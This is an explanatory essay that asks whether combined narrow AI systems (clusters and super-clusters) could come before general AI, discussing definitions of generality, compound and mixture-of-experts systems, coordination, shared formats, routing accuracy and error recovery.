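# Narrow AI Clusters and Super-Clusters: Could Combined Specialist Systems Come Before General AI?

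## Narrow AI, general AI and the proposed steps between them

A narrow AI cluster is a group of AI systems, each competent at one task or a few related tasks, that work together on jobs none of them could do alone. A narrow AI super-cluster joins several such groups from different domains so that work can pass between them. Some people expect AI to progress from single systems to clusters, then to super-clusters, and then to general intelligence. How plausible that order is depends on what "narrow" and "general" mean, whether engineers can make separate systems work as one, and how fast single systems become broad by themselves.

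### Narrow and general

A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks and cannot learn unrelated ones. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It cannot play chess or summarise a letter, and further training on proteins would not enable it to.

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. For example, such a system could draft a contract and teach itself an unfamiliar accounting program, both as well as a capable adult, without anyone having prepared it for either job.

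Researchers have pursued both narrow and general AI since the field began. According to AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a Stanford University study, narrow AI research aims to build systems that "excel on specific tasks", while general AI research aims for the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. In 2021 AI100 classed every state-of-the-art application as narrow. That classification is now out of date, because a large language model, which learns by predicting text, can translate, write code and explain a point of law without being rebuilt for each task. Such a model is not narrow, but people disagree about whether it is fully general, largely because they disagree about how much breadth is enough and how good a system has to be across that breadth.

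### Breadth comes in degrees

The best-known way to sort systems between narrow and general AI is the grid in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that most people know as "Levels of AGI". The grid rates systems on performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

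| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small tasks through software) |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | none in 2023 |
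| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none in 2023 |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the game players Deep Blue and AlphaGo | none in 2023 |
| 5. Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | none in 2023 |

A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. A "Competent AGI" must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may be far better at some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which put them at Level 1. Those ratings reflect the models of that time, and the one for mathematics is long out of date, but the grid's structure has lasted better. The grid also provides a reply to the researchers Blaise Agüera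 y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because generality is what matters. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial, but replied that a model that can attempt mathematics but isn't reliably right has breadth without enough depth.

In the heading of their "general" column, Morris and colleagues require a general system to have metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, as well as a wide range of tasks, because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. This requirement is important for the cluster idea. A combined system of a hundred specialists, each covering one task, would be broad, but it would not be general unless it could learn a new task or build a new component for it.

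Dividing AI into narrow and general leaves little room for systems in between. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat generality as a matter of degree and propose six levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, presents these levels as a correction to the binary. G.0 is no ability. A G.1 system masters one task but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related ones; AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at this level. A G.2 system masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several domains that require different abilities, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 there. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them. On this scale, the cluster forecast is that engineers will combine G.1 and G.2 components into a G.3 system, then keep combining until they reach G.4.

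In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's follow-up to the grid, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) imply that a group of systems can be placed on such a scale. They recommend testing a system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They admit the odd consequence that the score depends on what engineers have built around a model, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

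Their method is demanding, though. It compares a system with a broad sample of adults on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and metacognition, and plots a profile instead of a single score. A system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people manage. A cluster could score very well on perception and close to zero on learning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper that rejects the idea of intelligence as one linear quantity, holds that excellence at one type of task does not warrant assumptions about others. A cluster's best component is therefore poor evidence of what the whole cluster can do. The paper also holds that a mistake on an easy task does not, on its own, prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

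### From single systems to clusters

A hospital might run three narrow programs: one that reads scans, one that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations and one that schedules operating theatres. If engineers join them so that a finding on a scan leads to a checked prescription and a theatre booking, the hospital has something like a cluster. If they then join that cluster to one that runs the supply chain and another that handles insurance, the hospital has the beginnings of a super-cluster. The forecast is that this joining will continue until the combined systems cover most of what people do with their minds.

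The terms "narrow AI cluster" and "narrow AI super-cluster" have no standard definition or known originator, but the underlying idea is much easier to find in print. *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides the future of AI into the usual three stages of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. It classes Tesla's Autopilot, which drives a car, and IBM's Watson, which had generated music, as narrow AI. Both seem too broad for that stage, but the paper describes each as "a coordination of several narrow AIs". It therefore describes clusters without using the term, and treats them as narrow AI rather than as a separate stage.

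Simon (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, describes a school of thought to which he does not belong. Its members expect that if developers build enough applications, each for a specific problem, the applications will eventually grow together into a form of AGI. *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such a system to a corporation. A manager AI contracts out each task to an expert AI, and the separate AIs act together as one entity, as Microsoft does.

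In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England staff blog, Gharbawi observes that most discussions of AGI implicitly assume it will arrive as a single system. The most developed exceptions go by names other than "clusters". The main two are Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's 2019 model of a growing set of bounded services, and "patchwork AGI", the hypothesis that general capability will first appear in a group of systems that individually lack it.

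### One system made broader

Several writers have proposed a different middle stage, in which a single system widens instead of several being combined. Evidence for a widening system is easily mistaken for evidence that combination works. A scheme from the AGI researcher Pei Wang, which *Tumbug* (2024) sets out with examples, helps to separate the two. It can be illustrated with an expert system, which reasons from hand-written rules, and a neural network, which learns from data. In a "hybrid", a program calls whichever of the two it needs. In an "integrated" design, the two have fixed roles in one architecture, with the expert system conducting a search and the network supplying the rules of thumb that guide it. A "unified" design uses only one technique, so the rules themselves run on artificial neurons. Clusters fit the hybrid and integrated designs, while the single-system proposals lean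 towards the unified one.

Artificial expert intelligence, or AXI, is a label from about 2018 for systems that learn generally but within a limited field. Its proposer, a self-described outsider to machine learning, cited AlphaZero, which learned three board games with one method (though it needed fresh training for each), and GPT-2, an early language model that only generated text but could produce stories, poems and a little chess. The proposer objected to treating any system that does several things as a bundle of narrow ones, which is how Autopilot and Watson were placed in the bottom stage. The same writer later recalled predicting, in 2017 or 2018, that the 2020s would be full of in-between systems that people kept calling AGI. The prediction counts for little as a forecast because the writer could not find the original post, but it is a good description of single models growing broader.

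The term artificial adaptive intelligence comes from Kriuk's (2026) monograph, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence: The Missing Stage Between Narrow and General Intelligence*. Kriuk defines this stage as one in which a system performs competitively across a diverse range of tasks without needing any hyperparameters. These are settings that a person chooses and the system does not work out from data, such as the depth of a network or how fast it learns. Kriuk estimates that an applied project rarely involves fewer than fifty such choices and that some involve several hundred. Kriuk acknowledges that no existing system meets this definition.

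The definition rests on Kriuk's argument that larger models alone will not close the gap to general AI. Kriuk says scale has greatly improved coverage but only partly improved adaptation to new tasks without human help, since someone still has to write the prompts and choose the fine-tuning. It has done almost nothing for structure, as a huge language model keeps the same form even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem. A cluster could contain both, and its coordinator, the part that divides a task and chooses components, could send the problem to the decision tree. However, a cluster would do badly on Kriuk's own measure, because every component brings its own settings and every connection between components adds more.

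In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) argued that scaling had made language models general but progress in specialised skill remained very slow, and that the valuable applications need both. They added a "Broad" column to the levels grid for a "specialized generalist", a system that reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in at least one domain and does no worse than an unskilled person across a wide range of others. Later stages require expert skill in about 20% of everyday tasks and then in about 90%. The 20% figure is based on the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, which they took to mean that a fifth of skills handles nearly four-fifths of typical situations. They considered medical systems such as MedPrompt and Med-Gemini close to the lowest stage at the time.

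The specialized generalist proposal relies on a language model that acquires expertise, but its thresholds measure only performance. A chat model that passed every chess position to the chess engine Stockfish would play at a superhuman level and keep its general abilities, so judged by performance alone it would look like a specialized generalist. Finding out whether clusters are arriving therefore requires examining how a system gets its abilities. In a cluster they come from separately built components and the connections between them, whereas in the three rival proposals a single system acquires them.

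### What the forecast needs

The cluster forecast combines four premises:

1. Combination adds ability. Joined systems can do tasks that none of their components can do alone.
2. Integration is feasible. Engineers can make separately built systems exchange information and work reliably together, at a tolerable cost.
3. Enough combination approaches generality. As clusters and super-clusters grow, they come close to the full range of human cognitive tasks, including tasks that nobody planned for.
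4. The combined systems get there before a single general system does.

The four assumptions are not equally bold. The assumptions that combining systems adds ability and that integrating them is feasible require little more than that software engineering works. The claim that clusters will form a distinct stage also requires them to arrive before general AI, since otherwise they would not be a step towards it. Only the claim that clusters will grow into general AI requires all four assumptions.

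The forum post gives an everyday example from 2023 of systems gaining an ability when combined. A language model writes a script, a voice program reads it aloud and an image generator illustrates it, producing a video essay that none of the three could make alone. The example is sound, but it is weaker evidence about combinations of purely narrow systems because the script came from ChatGPT, a general-purpose model.

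Simon argues that narrow applications do not store information in a general form, so one cannot use what another has learned. Developers might join a language program to an image program, but the pair would not connect words with sights as a child does. Yet Simon suggests that specialised systems with a common underlying data structure could interact and together produce a more general intelligence. He therefore objects to how companies build components, rushing each to market on its own, rather than to combining them.

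A general AI must be able to learn new skills. Adding components lets a system do more tasks, but anyone who claims that this leads to general AI would need to explain why a system that can do enough tasks could also handle ones its components don't cover.

*How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* accepts that a generalist may eventually be able to imitate any specialist, while the reverse is not true. It argues that specialists could still be useful because they are more efficient. Even a very powerful generalist told to win a game of chess might simply run Stockfish, just as people who could train themselves to do long sums in their heads buy a calculator. This is a good reason to expect specialists to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to come before general AI, since a generalist must already exist to use Stockfish as a tool.

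## What would count as a cluster or a super-cluster

To check whether clusters are arriving, we need to distinguish a cluster from an ordinary program or a collection of ordinary programs. Neither "cluster" nor "super-cluster" has a standard definition, so we use the working definitions below to test the forecast. They are based on the set of tasks a system can do and how that set grows when developers connect one system to another.

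### Systems as sets of tasks

Take several narrow programs, each with its own set of tasks. Developers can leave them separate or join them:

- A toolbox is the programs side by side. It covers the union of their sets, meaning every task that at least one of them can do, and nothing more.
- A narrow AI cluster covers that union and at least one further task, which it reaches by chaining: one component's output becomes another's input. Developers built the components separately, each component is useful alone, and the system passes the work along without a person carrying it between programs.
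- A narrow AI super-cluster joins clusters from different domains, and at least one of its tasks needs components from more than one of them.
- A general system can also learn tasks that no chain of its existing components reaches.

The requirement to learn follows an established usage. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, Pei Wang (2007) quotes an explanation he wrote with Ben Goertzel, which says that a general system need not be able to solve every problem, but must have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), however, proposes that an "archipelago" of specialised experts would itself be general intelligence, because human intelligence may also consist mainly of brittle expertise in particular fields. On that view, a large enough cluster could count as general intelligence without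 learning anything new.

Two published ideas come close to the cluster. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest recognising patchwork AGI by whether a network of agents routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains. The first half of that test is almost the definition of a cluster, but it allows members that aren't narrow, as long as they fall short of AGI. The engineering term "compound AI system" is broader still. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) applies it to any system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, including pipelines made entirely of language models.

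Spoken translation illustrates the definition. A speech recogniser turns spoken French into written French, a translation program turns written French into written English, and a speech synthesiser reads written English aloud. As a toolbox, the three perform only these separate tasks. Chained in that order, they turn French speech into English speech, which none of them can do alone. Engineers have built such chains for decades. One, from the research institute ATR, handled conversations about travel, according to *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026).

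Single models now do the same job. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) compared chains with single models trained end to end, meaning all at once on the final result. Across 1,248 combinations of system and language, neither design was better overall. The chains were better at timing and at keeping the speaker's voice, the single models sounded more natural, and translation quality was about the same. Here too, an outside observer may not be able to tell whether a system is a cluster without inspecting how it was built.

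Checking the components can change whether a system with impressive results counts as a cluster. When people judged translated medical dialogues, they preferred the three-part chain 70% of the time. That chain used Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model, as its translator, so it was a composite system and not a cluster of narrow ones. Koudounas and colleagues also built chains around NLLB-200, which only translates, and those do qualify as clusters.

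### Counting the chains

Clusters are appealing partly because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of components. Twenty components can form 6,840 ordered chains of three different components (20 × 19 × 18). Adding one more component raises the total to 7,980, and a hundred components can form 970,200. If a fair share of these chains did something new, a modest collection of narrow programs would cover a very wide range of tasks.

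Most of them do nothing, because one program's output is usually no use as another's input. A chess engine cannot do anything with a transcript of a phone call. India's Bhashini project, which joins language programs from many suppliers across more than 20 languages, is small enough to work through completely. Maddireddy, Methukula and colleagues (2025), in *LoCoML*, describe the software that checks its connections. It handles four kinds of program: speech recognition, translation, speech synthesis and optical character recognition, which reads text from images. The rules allow these links:

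| Output from | May go to |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | translation, speech synthesis |
| Character recognition | translation, speech synthesis |
| Translation | another translation program, speech synthesis |
| Speech synthesis | speech recognition |

Four kinds of program can form 24 ordered chains of three different kinds, but only five of those chains obey these rules. Three of the five are detours. For example, reading the text in a photograph, speaking it aloud and then transcribing the speech just reproduces the text the first program extracted. The other two, spoken translation and reading a photographed page aloud in another language, do something new. The software also checks that the languages match, which removes more links in practice.

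That count leaves out some useful combinations. If the project has no program that translates directly between two languages, a designer can chain two translators through a bridge language such as English. Designers can also make more chains possible by writing adapters, small programs that reformat or clean up one component's output for the next.

Larger collections give a rough idea of how the proportion of tool pairs that can be linked varies. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) linked two tools whenever the output type of one matched the input type of the other. This linked 225 of 506 ordered pairs (about 44%) among 23 AI tools, and 449 of 1,560 (29%) among 40 multimedia tools. Matching types is a loose test, because a person's name and a chemical formula are both text. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore had a language model read the descriptions of 993 real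 online tools and judge whether one could use another's output. The model accepted about 83,000 of some 985,000 ordered pairs, or roughly 8%. In an earlier pilot, where a model picked tools at random, one tool's output was never usable as the next one's input.

A chain of three needs two working links. If links were spread evenly at Firefly's rate, about 49 of the 6,840 chains would work, and at the 44% rate about 1,350 would. Both numbers are illustrative, because real links bunch together, and neither accounts for working chains that are detours. Longer and branching chains would add to the total, but every link in them would also have to work. The number of possible chains is a poor measure of how much a cluster can do, which depends on how many chains connect and how many of those reach a task that somebody wants done.

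### Whether a super-cluster is anything new

The hospital has a super-cluster if work passes between its clinical and supply domains, as when a booking for a hip replacement makes the supply cluster order the right implant. If the two clusters merely appear on the same screen, the hospital has a toolbox of clusters.

In terms of task sets, a super-cluster is only a larger cluster. If we treat each cluster as one component with a larger set of tasks, the definition of a super-cluster becomes the definition of a cluster. Engineers already think in such layers. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) points out that a high-level coordinating program can act as the user of simpler agents, each of which has its own sensors and commands. The scheme allows any number of layers. The line between domains is also partly a convention, since surgery and pharmacy could be counted as one domain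 or two.

The pattern of connections would be a better reason to treat super-clusters as distinct. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching networks of agents for stable sub-networks that exchange a lot of information. If components were densely connected within each domain and only a few links ran between domains, the clusters would be visible in the network itself, however the domains were labelled. The links between domains might also be the hardest to build, because the same word can mean different things in each domain. An "urgent" operation and an "urgent" delivery may have very different deadlines. But the difference between clusters and super-clusters is still one of degree. The forecast predicts more connections over longer distances and gives no threshold for when clusters become a super-cluster.

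### Similar arrangements that are not clusters

Several common designs also combine models, and people could easily count them as evidence for clusters.

An ensemble gives one task to several models and merges their answers. In the simplest kind, the models vote. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) explains that voting works especially well when the models make complementary errors, so that the others can outvote a model where it is wrong. Three classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, give a correct majority about 90% of the time. The ensemble is more accurate, but it still does the same task as each member. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ensembles of language models, uses the label more broadly, to include systems that choose one suitable model for each request before any model answers. If its members were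 narrow, such a system would be a toolbox with a dispatcher.

A mixture-of-experts model is much less like a cluster than its name suggests. It is a neural network in which some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. For each word or word fragment, a router scores the experts, runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compares such models, including Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts at a time, and a Qwen3 model that runs about 6%. The developer normally trains the experts and the router together. An expert receives a list of numbers from the middle of the network and returns another list, so it can't do any task on its own.

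The experts also don't correspond to subjects in the way their name implies. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), an early study of Mixtral found that the choice of expert followed syntax more closely than topic. Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts and found that they did specific jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) did find some preference by subject. Groups of experts associated with a domain received a share of that domain's text that was about 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of other text, but individual experts still served several domains. This dispute doesn't affect the classification, since no expert is a usable system by itself.

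*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) is a borderline case. It merges independently trained domain experts into one mixture-of-experts model and trains a light router to coordinate them. This meets the requirement that developers build the components separately, but the experts don't count as narrow if each starts as a copy of a general-purpose language model, as is usual in this line of work.

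A team of copies of one general-purpose model fails for the same reason, and it also lacks the variety that makes a cluster worth building. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of firms made up of people and AI systems, give a simple way to see this. Each worker has a score for coding and a score for writing. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, a kind of average that a single low score drags down:

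competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". A team of identical coders stays at 1.8 regardless of its size. Copies can divide up a large job and finish it sooner, but they share the same gaps. Tomašev and colleagues note that giving agents different tools and instructions can turn them into specialists in practice. Such copies may handle new tasks as a group, although the model inside each one is still not narrow.

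### Parts first or whole first

Wang's hybrid, integrated and unified designs also differ in what developers make first. In a hybrid project, they start with the parts, which may turn out to be incompatible. In an integrated project, they start with the architecture, so they must separate the functions cleanly, specify each one and coordinate them all. In a unified project, they start with a single core and extend it step by step, so success depends on how widely the core's technique can be applied.

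The cluster forecast depends on hybrid systems working, which Wang considers unlikely. In Emerj's interview *Putting the Horse Before the Cart*, Wang said that separately built parts fail to work together "9.99 times out of 10", and that developers who have no idea of the whole cannot define the parts correctly. The number is a figure of speech, and Wang, who works on a unified system, added that nobody has proved the hybrid approach impossible. Spoken translation is clearly a hybrid that works, but its developers knew exactly what the whole was for before they connected the parts, which is the condition Wang insists on.

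In practice the hybrid and integrated types overlap. Molina describes how robot builders use ROS, shared software that lets separate modules exchange messages. One group can write a navigation module for this existing system and another can write a module for moving an arm, and both modules can go into robots that neither group had in mind. Such a robot can count as a cluster if its modules are narrow and useful elsewhere. If every part was made for that robot and is useless elsewhere, it is better described as a single system with parts.

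### Three hard cases

A smartphone full of apps is mostly a set of separate tools. Its owner can photograph a menu, copy the text into a translation app and paste the result into a message, but the owner chooses the steps and moves the work between apps. If the phone got credit for the result, any set of tools would count as general, because a person can find a use for almost anything. Tomašev and colleagues face the same problem with groups that include people. They would still count such a group as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the people did only narrow or physical jobs while the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. The phone fails that test because its owner chooses the steps. It does contain small clusters wherever apps call one another automatically, as when a calendar passes an address to a map app, which works out when to leave.

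An older voice assistant is a cluster in the full sense. One component transcribes the request, another sorts it into one of a fixed list of types, a third looks up the weather or sets a timer, and a fourth speaks the reply. Together they can answer a spoken question about the weather, which none of them could do alone, and none of them is general. It is a modest cluster, though, because it can't work out which of its abilities might help with a type of request that isn't on the list.

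A language model that calls a chess engine is more capable than that assistant but further from being a cluster. The engine supplies the analysis and the language model puts it into plain English, so together they can probably explain why a move loses better than either could alone. However, the language model is general-purpose. Without the engine, it can still translate, write code and discuss chess, though it discusses chess less reliably, while the engine alone can only analyse chess positions. Nearly all of the system's breadth therefore comes from the language model, which is also the coordinator.

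### When the coordinator is general

The chess example points to the main difficulty with the idea, which is how broad the coordinator has to be. When developers know the tasks in advance, the coordinator can follow fixed rules. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes compound systems in which ordinary algorithms dispatch requests, check output and merge results, using control logic that requires no understanding. By contrast, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the same field, defines a compound AI system as one that includes a language model.

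A narrow coordinator can do more than follow fixed routes. *Self-Wiring Question Answering Systems* (2016) presents a program that assembles its own chains of modules. It checks whether the type of output from one module falls within the types that another accepts, then extends the most promising chain until it produces an answer. But the program only answers questions, and its designers had to describe every module's input and output in a shared formal vocabulary.

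Suppose someone tells a super-cluster, "My mother is flying to Lisbon on Friday and her hearing aid has just broken." The useful components might include a repair directory, an airline's assistance service and a captioning program. To find them, the coordinator must work out what the person needs, although the message contains no request, and judge whether the combined result would help. A coordinator that can do this for almost any problem, including ones its developers never considered, already has much of what people mean by general intelligence, so the super-cluster is no longer a combination of narrow systems. Otherwise, the cluster can handle only the kinds of task its coordinator was built to recognise, however many components it has.

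One possible solution is to have no central coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues consider it conceivable that agents could borrow or buy skills from one another. But each agent would still have to recognise that it needed help, find a suitable partner and judge the result, so the system would still need the ability to coordinate, spread across its agents.

Another approach is to treat coordination as a narrow skill. Imas and colleagues do something similar in an example where coordinators score only 1 for coding and 1 for writing, the lowest in the economy. Adding a coordinator to a firm of six specialists still makes all six more productive, and it raises the best firm size from six to seven. So the idea that a poor worker could be a good coordinator is at least coherent. The example isn't evidence that a machine could coordinate unfamiliar work without broad understanding, because Imas and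 colleagues assign coordination a separate score and their coordinators are people.

Developers have mostly taken the third option. Molina describes a recent design in which specialised tools handle perception and action while a language model assesses the situation and plans. Such a model is general-purpose without necessarily being general AI, so a system built around it could still be a stage before AGI. But this changes the forecast, because a single model becomes broad first and then uses narrow systems for what it does badly.

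## What it takes to make separate systems work as one

After choosing a coordinator, engineers still have to connect the cluster's components reliably and at a tolerable cost. The forecast's second premise is that they can do this. They join programs every day, but mostly case by case. Drawing on workshops of AI researchers, Gil and Selman (2019) concluded in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* that the field could build individual abilities but had no "Science of Integration" for combining them. Researchers did not know whether the best design was one undivided system, a fixed set of modules or modules that rearrange themselves. They also did not know how components that store knowledge in different forms should exchange it.

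A cluster needs a shared format for information, a coordinator, a common memory, a way to detect and recover from errors, and a way to tell which component caused a failure.

### A shared format

Suppose 20 components each use a different format, and any of them may need to exchange work with any other. Engineers must build a link for every pair, which is 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links. If every component instead connects to a central hub that uses one agreed format, engineers need to build only 20 links. For 100 components, they would need 4,950 links without the hub and 100 with it.

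Companies have run into this cost. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement about one of the connection standards described below, engineers in finance and supply chains had to write custom code for each pair of agents from different suppliers. (An agent here is a program that carries out multi-step tasks, usually using a language model.) The foundation says the main expense was linking the agents, not the agents themselves.

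A hub reduces the number of links that engineers write, but any two of the 20 components can still affect each other, which makes 190 pairs. Systems that share a format may also interpret the same message differently. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides communication into three layers: delivering a message, giving it a structure both sides can read, and ensuring both sides interpret it the same way. It reviews 18 standards for connecting agents and finds that most handle the first two layers fairly well and the third poorly. Its example is the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but a program can receive the instruction intact and in a readable format and still book a flight to the wrong one.

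The hospital cluster could fail in the same way. By convention, a scan from the front shows the patient's left side on the right of the picture. The scan reader might report a fracture "on the left", referring to the left of the picture, and the scheduling program might record it as the patient's left. Surgery would then be booked for the wrong leg, even though the message arrived intact.

Researchers tried to standardise meaning with two agent languages, KQML in the 1990s and FIPA-ACL in the early 2000s. Both labelled each message with its purpose, such as asking, telling or proposing. FIPA-ACL also had a field for the ontology, the formal vocabulary that the message used. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that this "named the problem without solving it", because two agents with different vocabularies had no way to reconcile them. The formal vocabularies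 were also cumbersome to build and maintain. Newer standards dropped them, which made connecting programs much easier but left the problem of meaning to whoever builds the system.

### A coordinator that assigns the work

A coordinator can make mistakes when splitting a job, assigning the tasks or combining the results, but the effect of a wrong assignment is the easiest to calculate.

Take a cluster in which each specialist is right 95% of the time on its own kind of task and 30% of the time on any other. The alternative is one generalist that is right 88% of the time on everything. If the coordinator sends a fraction *r* of tasks to the right specialist, the cluster's accuracy is:

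0.95*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*) = 0.30 + 0.65*r*

With 90% correct routing, the cluster scores 88.5%, half a point better than the generalist. The specialists' seven-point advantage has almost disappeared, because one task in ten goes to a component that will probably get it wrong.

A super-cluster adds a layer of coordination, with one coordinator picking the domain and another picking the specialist within it. If each is right 90% of the time, only 81% of tasks reach the right specialist and accuracy falls to about 82.7%, more than five points below the generalist's.

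Setting 0.30 + 0.65*r* equal to 0.88 gives the break-even point, *r* = 0.58/0.65, or about 89%. The same calculation shows how quickly the requirement rises as the generalist improves:

| Generalist's accuracy | Routing accuracy needed with one layer | Needed in each of two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 84.6% | 92.0% |
| 88% | 89.2% | 94.5% |
| 92% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are illustrative and don't describe a particular system. They assume that every task has one right specialist, that the coordinator is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks, that nobody notices a wrong assignment, and that every wrong specialist does equally badly. The last assumption may understate how well super-clusters perform, since a wrong specialist from the right domain might do better than one from the wrong domain. If the former scored 60% instead of 30%, the two-layer system would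 reach about 85.4%, still below the generalist.

Two layers of routing can also be more accurate than one, because choosing among ten domains and then among ten specialists may be easier than choosing among a hundred specialists at once. If the single choice were right 75% of the time and each of the two smaller choices were right 90% of the time, two layers would send 81% of tasks to the right specialist, compared with 75% for one.

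The largest gain comes from combining the two approaches. Suppose the coordinator flags a fifth of the tasks as doubtful, including all its mistakes, and sends them to the generalist. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 88%, or 93.6%, better than either the specialists or the generalist alone. But this only works if the coordinator can recognise its doubtful cases and the generalist already exists.

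### A common memory

Components also need access to each other's findings. In the simplest design, message passing, each component sends its output directly to the next one that needs it, as in the spoken-translation chain. This works well when engineers know the route in advance. But suppose the hospital's scan reader finds a broken hip and messages the scheduler, which books a theatre for the next morning. The prescription program records that the patient takes a blood thinner, which makes surgery riskier. If no engineer foresaw the need for a link from prescriptions to scheduling, that information never reaches the scheduler.

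A blackboard system replaces direct messages with a shared workspace. The design is best known from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s. *ARIADNE* (2026), a paper on agents that write programs, explains that such a board accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results as well as finished answers, and that every component can use them. In the hospital it might work like this:

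1. The scan reader posts a probable hip fracture and how confident it is.
2. The scheduler reads the entry and posts a provisional theatre booking.
3. The prescription program reads the booking and posts a warning about the blood thinner.
4. The scheduler reads the warning and moves the operation.

Nobody had to link prescriptions to scheduling directly, because each component connects only to the blackboard. This also makes new components easier to add. A blackboard still needs coordination, so a control unit decides which component acts next when several could contribute.

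The board also creates problems. Every component must be able to interpret the entries, so the confusion between left and right would remain. One wrong entry can mislead every component that reads it. Components also have more to read as the board fills. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) revived the design for language models. Its control unit, which includes a language model, selects the agents, and each selected agent receives the whole board as input. If ten agents take turns adding 500 words each to an empty board, the tenth has to read 4,500 words and the group reads 22,500 in total. A cluster of narrow programs would probably need filters so that each program receives only the entries it can use.

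### Detecting errors and recovering from them

A long chain of components can be unreliable even if each one seems reliable. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. The chain could succeed as often as 95% of the time if all the steps fail on the same difficult cases, but only 50% of the time if no two steps ever fail on the same case. The calculation also assumes that each step keeps its 95% rate inside the chain. A translator that is 95% accurate on clean text may do worse on text from a speech recogniser, even when the recogniser's mistakes are small.

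Checking each step can recover much of the loss. Suppose a checker catches 80% of failures and never rejects good work, and each failure it catches gets one retry with the usual 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the ten-step chain about 89% of the time. Unlimited retries would raise that only to about 90%, because retries can't fix a mistake the checker misses. With a single retry, a checker that caught 95% of failures would raise the chain's success rate to about 95%.

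However, rerunning a component often repeats the mistake, because many narrow programs always give the same output for the same input. The coordinator has to change the input, use another component or ask a person.

In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built a small system that uses this kind of loop. One agent turns a written description into a formal model of the things described and how they relate, in a notation that other software can convert into code. A second agent uses a parser to check that the formal model follows the notation's grammar. If the parser finds an error, a coordinating agent adds the details to the request and the first agent tries again. Once the notation is correct, a third agent uses a language model to check whether the formal model matches the original description. The loop stops when both checks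 pass or the attempts run out.

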